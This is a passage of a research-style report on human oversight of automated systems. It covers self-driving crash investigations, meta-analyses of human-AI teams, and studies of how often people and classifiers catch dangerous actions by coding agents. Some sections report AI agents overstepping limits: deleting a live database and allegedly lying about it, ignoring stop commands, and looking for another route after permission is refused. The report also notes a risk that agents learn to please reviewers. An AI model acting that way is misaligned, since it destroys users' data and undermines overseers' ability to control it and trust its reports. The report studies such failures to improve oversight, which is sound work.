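On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera pointed at the operator.

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car still travelling at 39 mph.

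The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works.

Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and Uber's own software could not brake hard when a crash was imminent because the company relied on the operator to do that. Uber had stopped putting two operators in each car. It had a policy of randomly checking camera footage of its operators but could not give investigators records of any checks on phone use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

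The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, but named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". As The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains, such a person takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, even if the system made their job nearly impossible.

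### Tesla's robotaxis with and without a monitor

Tesla's robotaxi service is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car. Unsupervised rides began in January 2026, and by September Tesla had removed the monitors from most of the service outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*.

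The monitored figures in the table come from federal crash reports described by Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, and by CBS News. The unmonitored figures come from Tesla's first safety report on the service, summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*.

| | With monitors, July to November 2025 | Without monitors, 22 January to 18 October 2026 |
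|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | About 500,000 | 3.1 million |
| All reported crashes | 9 | Not given |
| Crashes with injuries | 2, both minor | 0 |

If the risk of injury per mile had been the same in both periods, the chance of both injury crashes falling in the monitored miles would be only about 2%, so the difference is probably not just luck. But the later cars had newer software, drove in more cities and ran without monitors because Tesla had judged them ready. The improvement therefore doesn't show that removing the monitors made the service safer.

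The nine crashes may also overstate the risk. Tesla had one every 55,000 miles, while Jacobs gives the human rate as one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. But some of the nine were minor, and IIHS notes that robotaxi companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample from 2021 to 2024, Tesla would have had about one such crash every 250,000 miles. The true share is probably higher, because the government stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in 2025. The monitored cars may therefore have been anywhere from about as safe as human drivers to clearly less safe, and there is no sign that the monitors made them safer than human drivers.

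Human intervention caused at least two of Tesla's crashes. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, sped up and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor on board, Engadget reports.

Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the 3.1 million unmonitored miles. *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) reports that this benchmark uses local police data. If the estimate is sound, zero injury crashes is a good result and would be very unlikely by chance. But the estimate for pedestrians and cyclists is slightly more than half a crash, so an average human driver would also have had a better-than-even chance of hitting none. The robotaxis also drive mostly at low speed and away from motorways,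 according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*, which makes serious injuries less likely.

Critics dispute how well the service is doing. In November 2026, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) argued from federal data in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles driven. Tesla's headline count includes only crashes that involve an injury, an opened airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, so minor crashes could rise without affecting its clean record. Tesla could help settle the matter by publishing all crashes and miles for cars with and without monitors. Its safety report leaves out the Bay Area, where every car still has a safety driver.

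### Would the same car be safer without its driver?

The evidence doesn't show that removing the human backup makes automated driving safer. Waymo's figures compare its driverless cars with human drivers, while the studies of partial automation compare similar cars with and without the feature. Waymo's comparison covers city streets and excludes freeways, where people mainly use partial automation. The sensors and software also differ, so removing the driver from a Nissan that can't handle an intersection wouldn't enable it to drive like a Waymo.

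Any comparison of Waymo's supervised and driverless miles will favour the driverless cars, even if the supervisors prevented many crashes, because the supervised miles include earlier, worse versions of the cars. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 but did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020. It removed the drivers only after years of testing with them, when the cars had already shown they rarely needed help. By early 2023 it had driven just one million miles without a driver, with two police-reportable collisions (Waymo, 2023).

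In the Uber crash, the operator did nothing useful until it was too late. Removing the operator would not have saved the pedestrian, because the car could not brake for her, but working emergency braking might have. A distracted supervisor is not much better than none, but the danger comes from relying on one instead of a safer machine.

To isolate the effect of the human, a company would have to run the same cars and software on the same routes and randomly choose which trips had a safety driver. It would also have to count near misses, because serious crashes are too rare to compare in a small trial. The public data don't allow even a simple comparison of crashes per mile with and without a safety driver. IIHS found 25 police-reportable crashes in which people were supervising Waymo's automation, but companies don't have to report how many miles they drive under supervision.

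### Work that can wait

An agent doing office work can usually stop without harm, but a car at 45 mph can't pause in traffic while someone thinks. The agent can leave a doubtful refund request open until a clerk has read the file, and a pull request does no damage while it waits for a reviewer. An approval gate therefore mostly removes the most dangerous part of the takeover problem, which is having only a few seconds between noticing a fault and suffering its effects, although a reviewer with plenty of time can still be inattentive.

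The same problem arises when agents act immediately. The developer in Kumar and colleagues' study who lost a test log to an unprompted command was watching the screen, much as the Volvo drivers were watching the road. An engineer who supervises agents with access to live databases or payments is in a similar position, often with several agents to watch. Telling that engineer to pay attention is unlikely to be enough. It would be safer to make the agent pause before risky actions, or to have software block those actions automatically, much as emergency braking stops a car.

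Waymo's success also gives little reason to stop reviewing an agent's work. Waymo can compare its crashes with decades of police records on the same kind of driving, and it has covered enough miles to measure how often even fairly rare injuries happen. Most companies don't know how often their own clerks make a $2,000 mistake, so they would struggle to tell whether an unattended agent makes fewer.

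## Across all experiments, do people and AI together beat the better of the two alone?

Two large meta-analyses found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely, and the combination often beat both. In most of the older experiments, a person made a judgement after seeing an AI's advice, so these experiments are more informative about copilots and human vetoes than about agents that work through many steps.

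### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

One experiment may report the percentage of correct diagnoses and another may report marks out of seven for an essay. A meta-analysis converts such results to a common scale and averages them. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of the spread between people's scores:

g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation × small-sample correction

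Suppose 20 clerks with AI average 78 points on a test, 20 clerks without it average 72, and the standard deviation is 12. The difference is 6 points, or 6 / 12 = 0.50 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate such differences, so the correction multiplies this by about 0.98, giving g = 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Now suppose a second experiment with 400 clerks finds g = −0.10. If both experiments measured the same true effect, the larger one should count about ten times as much, and the average would be −0.05. But AI may really help with one task and hurt with another. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore use a random-effects model, which weights each result by

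1 / (variance from sampling + variance of the true effects).

In 2024, they estimated the variance of the true effects for synergy at 1.19, far more than the sampling variance of either invented experiment. With that value, the small experiment counts almost as much as the large one, and the average becomes +0.18. The pooled figure is therefore closer to an average over experiments than over participants. Their full model also accounts for experiments that contribute several related results.

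### The same pattern with older and newer AI

The 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update on generative AI that shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation (team against the person alone) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
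| Effect sizes with a score for AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy (team against the better of the two) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

All four averages differ from zero by more than chance would easily explain. The two synergy figures do not clearly differ from each other, so they don't show that collaboration has got worse, but they also give no sign that it has improved. In the 2024 data, synergy seemed to improve from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from early 2023, but that trend does not continue in the update.

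The gains over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. Neither analysis found clear evidence of this problem when comparing people and AI together with the better of the two alone.

### Why overriding a stronger AI lowers the result

Suppose the AI is right in a share A of cases and the person in a share H. If the person replaces the AI's answer with their own in a randomly chosen share s of cases, the team's accuracy is

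T = (1 − s) × A + s × H = A − s × (A − H).

When the AI is more accurate than people, overriding it at random lowers accuracy on average. In the fake-review experiment described earlier, the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and the two together 69%. The formula gives that 69% if people replaced the AI's answer at random in about 22% of cases. In 100 reviews, the AI would have been right on about 16 of those 22 and the person on about 12, a loss of four correct answers.

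People can turn this loss into a gain if they know when to intervene. Suppose the 22 reviews include 15 of the AI's 27 mistakes. The person still gets 12 of the 22 right, but the AI would have got only seven, so the team's accuracy rises to 78%. The experiment's 69% doesn't prove that people chose at random, because they could have got the same result by overriding the AI more often with a little skill. But any skill they had didn't make up for their weaker answers.

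The formula also fits a pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. When the AI was stronger alone, augmentation was larger (+0.74, compared with +0.40 when the person was stronger), but synergy was negative. If people mix in their own answers at random, a bigger gap between the AI and the person increases both the gain over the person and the loss relative to the AI.

In the bird experiment, the team beat both the people alone and the AI alone. Random mixing can never do that, so people must have chosen well between their own answers and the AI's. This is possible only if people and the AI make different mistakes. In tests on recognising images, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports a gain of 4.2% from combining a person and an AI whose errors were only weakly correlated. With more strongly correlated errors, the gain was 0.3%, which could easily be due to chance.

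### Conditions associated with better results

| 2024 meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Work divided in advance | 4 | +0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |
| Work not divided in advance | 366 | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.08 |

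In a decision task, people choose among set options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams of people and AI had better results on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but the 34 effect sizes for creation tasks are too few to show that the average team beat the better of the person or AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let a person supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts.

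The relative strength of people and AI may also explain some of this difference. In the update, AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks. The two were closer on creation tasks, so a person who changed the AI's work there was at less risk of making it worse.

The update also found greater augmentation when the AI explained its answers. This may be because people accepted more of its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If the AI is more accurate than the people using it, accepting more of its advice improves their scores even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

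### Dividing the work instead of sharing the judgement

Three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance:

| Division of work | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists give feedback on a patient's data, then the AI makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| The AI classifies some images and sends the rest to a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| The AI drafts a summary, then a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

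In the first two experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone, even though the AI alone was stronger than the people alone. The therapists added information before the AI made its judgement. In the image experiment, the AI had learned to predict people's answers in addition to its own, so it could send an image to a person when it expected the person to do better. In the third experiment, people wrote better summaries from scratch than they did by editing the AI's drafts.

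The update again found better results when people and AI divided the work. The evidence for synergy is modest (p = 0.031), and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for testing many characteristics. Testing ten unrelated characteristics would give about a 27% chance of at least one p-value this low by luck (1 − 0.969^10). Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

In TechTarget's *Humans and AI*, Vaccaro recommends a similar division for medical images, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. This works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy, because the person never sees the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

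### How well does the finding hold up?

The comparison is demanding because researchers identify the better party after seeing the results. Even if people and AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combined result is measured against that higher score. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) shows that, on average, the best of several noisy estimates never understates the true best.

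*Valuing Winners* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this bias when two equally good groups have n members each and the same spread. The higher average overstates the truth by about 0.56 / √n standard deviations, or 0.08 for groups of 50. The groups would have to be as small as about three members each for this bias alone to produce a synergy estimate of −0.35. It may therefore make the losses look somewhat larger, but it is unlikely to explain them.

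A manager also has to choose before knowing whether people or AI are better at the task. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams of people and AI beat the weaker of the two by 1.14, so combining them protected against picking the weaker one. Across all experiments, including those where people were stronger, teams scored 0.30 higher than AI alone, though this difference was not statistically significant. The case for using AI alone is therefore much stronger once a pilot has shown that it is better than people at the task.

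The update's synergy result comes from only 54 of 451 experiments, which is a more serious weakness. Researchers may be more likely to test AI alone on self-contained tasks that it can finish, which would favour the AI. Both meta-analyses also exclude tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone.

The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, and review can take a year or more, so its evidence lags behind current models. If newer models are stronger than people on more tasks, the usual pattern would mean larger losses from shared judgements, but people may also have become better at using AI.

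AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An agent from a different model family also checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if that agent missed nothing, finding no such errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all papers. Random errors of this kind would probably not reverse the result, but repeatedly misreading which group worked alone could.

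The biggest limitation is how much the results vary. In the update, an estimated 93.8% of the variation in synergy (the I² statistic) reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Removing eight outlying experiments moved the average closer to zero, from −0.35 to −0.20.

If the true effects in the 2024 data followed a bell curve, the estimated variance implies that about 42% of them favoured the human-AI team. The raw results are similar, with 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) favouring the team in decision tasks scored by accuracy. The average is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a new workflow, but results vary too much for it to replace testing.

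### What the averages mean for a human veto

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result is fairly direct evidence against giving a person the final say on every judgement when the AI is known to be better. If an AI is better than a shop's clerks at deciding which refunds meet the policy, a clerk who reconsiders every case may reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones. The clerk could add more by handling cases the AI is unsure about or by supplying facts it doesn't have.

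But a veto can lower accuracy and still save money. Suppose it causes four extra ordinary mistakes per 100 decisions, at $50 each. Those mistakes cost $20,000 per 10,000 decisions, so the veto breaks even if it also prevents one $20,000 mistake over the same number of decisions, before counting the clerk's wages. As with the fraudulent refund in the shop example, a small experiment would probably not include the expensive mistake.

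According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of the 2024 paper objected that average performance doesn't capture rare failures, which are the main reason people supervise AI in high-stakes work. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and proposed measures that account for how likely and how serious different errors are, but they did not recalculate their results with them.

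Average quality also leaves out the human time needed to achieve it. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people who corrected an AI's annotations raised its score from 93.4% to 96.9%. They worked faster than people without AI, but the AI alone would have been faster still. Whether the 3.5 points are worth the extra work depends on how much the AI's uncorrected errors would matter.

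### Approving every order in an inventory game

The averages are a weaker guide to work in which one decision affects the next. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people manage a shop's stock in a classroom game under several arrangements. A language model could use a standard ordering formula but didn't have to follow its recommendation.

| Who decided the orders | Normalised profit |
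|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model alone | 0.482 |
| Language model, with optional human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who saw the model's recommendation before each order | 0.534 |

People who approved or changed each order earned about 10% more than the model alone. They noticed, for example, that some deliveries had never arrived, while the model sometimes still counted them as on the way. People who gave only occasional guidance did no better than the model alone.

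An average like this can suggest synergy even when no individual achieves it. Suppose the AI scores 0.5, and half the people score 0.3 alone and the other half 0.7. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the average rises to 0.6. That is higher than both the AI's score and the average person's score alone, yet nobody has beaten the better of their own score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did beat the better of the two, but the average individual gain was clearly positive for only one of the three products.

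The model alone scored about the same as the person advised by the formula, so neither had a large advantage that the other could reduce. The game also let people see the model's reasoning and correct every order, which would be much harder with an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way to give guidance could narrow or reverse the gap between approving each order and guiding the model occasionally.

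## How often do human checkpoints catch costly errors?

In two experiments on approving an agent's actions, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands and about three in five unauthorised actions. The rate in everyday work is unknown, because nobody has a full count of the errors that reviewers catch and miss. Checks seem to work worst when dangerous requests are rare among many harmless ones, as they usually would be in everyday work.

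### Four conditions for a working check

A clerk who approves refunds prepared by an AI agent can stop a wrong refund only if the clerk sees the relevant action, has time to examine it, recognises the error and can still reverse the action.

Suppose the agent prepares 100 wrong refunds. The approval screen shows the faulty detail in 90 of them. The clerk has time to look properly at 80% of those 90, which is 72, and recognises the error in 70% of the 72, which is about 50. The catch rate is therefore

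0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50.

If the money is already unrecoverable in a tenth of the cases the clerk catches, the check prevents only about 45 of the 100 losses, even though each condition for preventing a loss is met at least 70% of the time.

Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. Multiplying averages from separate studies could give the wrong answer, because the conditions affect one another. For example, a clerk in a hurry looks at fewer cases and is also worse at recognising errors in them.

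The catch rate also can't exceed its smallest factor. If the screen shows the fault in only 30% of cases, training the clerk can't raise the catch rate above 30%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a coding agent that asks permission to run a short setup command. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script it runs.

Other checks fail because the human gets involved too late. Drivers who take over from a car often have too little time, and Alibaba's workers often joined a chat too late to undo the customer's frustration. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks a human only after it has done something irreversible.

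### Users approve 97% of requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users click without reading.

Human checkpoints may well catch costly errors, but an approval rate can't prove it. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 100 and has an approval rate of 99.9%. Another reviewer refuses 3,000 harmless requests out of personal taste, approves all 100 dangerous ones, and has an approval rate of 97%.

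Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as design choices, so many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence of careless approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved, without close review, at least one of seven kinds of action, which included reading secret files and running destructive commands.

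Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards would not reveal the damage.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the survey measured what people said they did, not how many errors they missed.

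Many users have also removed the human check. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, and the testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring.

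Users refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, and a developer connected to a real customer database might read more carefully. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher for developers to stop most such commands.

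The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue and habit are likely causes, but the testers who answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If human and machine errors had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of them.

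The classifier has done somewhat worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could range from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic warns that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

People did better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent that sent messages, spent money and deleted files. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a model reviewed the actions for the second group, and the third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four types of action.

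| Who decided | Requests per person | Unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, one action at a time | 18.0 | About 60% |
| A model, one action at a time | Not given | About 54% |
| Rules set by the person in advance | 10.9 | About 40% |

The percentages are approximate calculations from Yan's counts and the reported differences between groups.

Yan's participants may have caught far more than Anthropic's testers because nearly two in five of their agent's actions were unauthorised, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had also just practised judging examples of each type of action. Real work probably resembles Anthropic's test more closely, though real users have more to lose than either group.

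Errors are harder to catch when the finished work looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail. When faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, and some saw the evidence but misread it.

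A reviewer can spend time on a check and still miss the error. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Reviewers who do this would not catch the silent faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

### Recruiters with a better AI

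Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The Straits Times mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers. But people may also check less because they have good reason to expect the machine to be right.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. A recruiter can rely on the AI or spend effort to find the right answer. If the effort of checking offsets a tenth of the value of a correct decision, checking is worthwhile only when the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A better AI puts more cases below that threshold, so the recruiter checks fewer cases and misses the errors in the rest. Total accuracy can therefore fall as the AI improves, although this version of the model assumes that a recruiter who checks always finds the right answer.

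To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging applicants only on math ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy. The main results cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

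| | No AI | Weaker AI (75%) | Better AI (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's recommendation | | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20.2 seconds | About 30 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds less per application with the better AI than with the weaker one. Recruiters with no AI spent about as long as those with the better AI, so the difference arose because the weaker AI made people work longer. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application did not clearly differ.

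The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence (p ≈ 0.05).

A rough calculation gives the catch rates. A recruiter decides correctly by following good advice or rejecting bad advice. If G is the share of advice followed, T the share of correct decisions and A the AI's accuracy, the share of all cases in which the recruiter followed bad advice is

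(G − T + 1 − A) / 2.

For every 100 applications, the weaker AI gave bad advice on 25, and recruiters followed about one of those. The better AI gave bad advice on 15, and recruiters followed about seven. This implies that recruiters caught roughly 95% of the weaker AI's bad advice and 52% of the better AI's. But the two AIs made different mistakes, and the better AI's may have been harder to spot, so reduced effort by recruiters may not explain the whole drop.

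For every 100 applications, recruiters with the better AI rejected about eight of its 15 bad recommendations but also about 18 of its 85 good ones, so they made about ten more mistakes than the AI would have made alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that simple prediction tasks like this don't need the recruiters. He also notes that the instructions used warmer praise for the better AI, such as "very well" instead of "well". This wording may have influenced recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

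### Why incidents don't reveal a catch rate

Yan describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She recognised the problem as it happened but had no reliable way to stop the agent, because her instruction to stop was only text that the agent could fail to follow.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a news report whose headline alleges that the agent then lied about it. Such a false account makes the first condition harder to meet, because the person can no longer rely on the agent to report what it did.

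AI companies' own agents have also exceeded their instructions. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared code branches, and another tried to change a production database. Anthropic also describes three actions that its classifier stopped, including one that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Outsiders know about these near misses only because Anthropic wanted to show that the classifier worked.

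Most companies have no such reason to publish their near misses, and nobody can calculate a catch rate without them. If the news reported ten agent errors that caused serious damage last year, the catch rate would be 50% if reviewers had stopped ten others and 99% if they had stopped 990, but the news coverage would be the same in both cases.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make the effect clear. Some reports fall in both groups. The counts show common ways for a check to fail, but they don't mean that review fails 36% of the time.

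Companies may have to act before they know what share of errors their reviewers catch. Amazon has required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times. Senior engineers are probably better at recognising errors, but the rule also gives them more to review. If they run out of time, they could miss errors they would otherwise have recognised.

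A company could measure its own catch rate by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. It would need a fair number of them, because a reviewer who catches 15 out of 20 has a measured rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The planted errors must also be as rare and as hard to spot as real ones, or the measured rate will be too high. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff performance.

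### Can better design keep reviewers alert?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more plans, commands and results than a person can follow, so people begin to approve them by habit. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

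The evidence for these steps is uneven. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test is consistent with the first step, and students who delegated their programming understood their own code less well. Neither result shows that professionals lose the ability to supervise agents over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential risk, not an observed one.

In Yan's experiment, setting rules in advance cut requests by 39%, but the rules group still blocked less than the group asked to approve each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead. The rules also took time to set up, so the total time people spent was not reliably lower. Sending fewer requests could give people more time for each, but it may help only if software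 handles routine cases well, which participants' own rules mostly did not do.

Another remedy is to require approval before irreversible steps and let the agent do the rest alone. Developers seem to want this, since 65% in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The software has to enforce the pause, as the deleted inbox shows, and it has to block the outcome, not just one command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission, so a user who refuses access to a password file may also need to forbid any other action that depends on the password.

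Clearer requests could help people see what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in products show only a line of raw command text. More informative displays, such as before-and-after comparisons, appear mainly for file edits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected such comparisons were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review. But these developers may simply be more careful, so the survey result doesn't show that clearer displays would change other people's behaviour.

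A clear summary can also mislead if it leaves out what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking summaries against the raw record of the agent's actions. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions.

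## How far can these comparisons be trusted?

Most of these comparisons show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size, and few isolate what the person contributes. Some of their flaws favour unattended AI and others favour supervision, so averaging many studies doesn't reliably remove the errors.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

METR ran a trial of AI-assisted programming between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a computer decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

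Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The unadjusted gap was even larger, at 34%, but Becker and colleagues corrected for the AI group's tasks being slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between groups, but some chance differences remain in a trial of this size.

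Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of the codebases. Someone starting a small new project might well have gained time.

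The trial's main strength is that developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more pieces. That is a risk in the GitHub adoption studies that count commits and pull requests.

The gap of nearly 40 points between believed and measured gains is a reason to distrust self-reports. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked in several ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference may arise because people use AI to build things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

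### When developers refuse to work without AI

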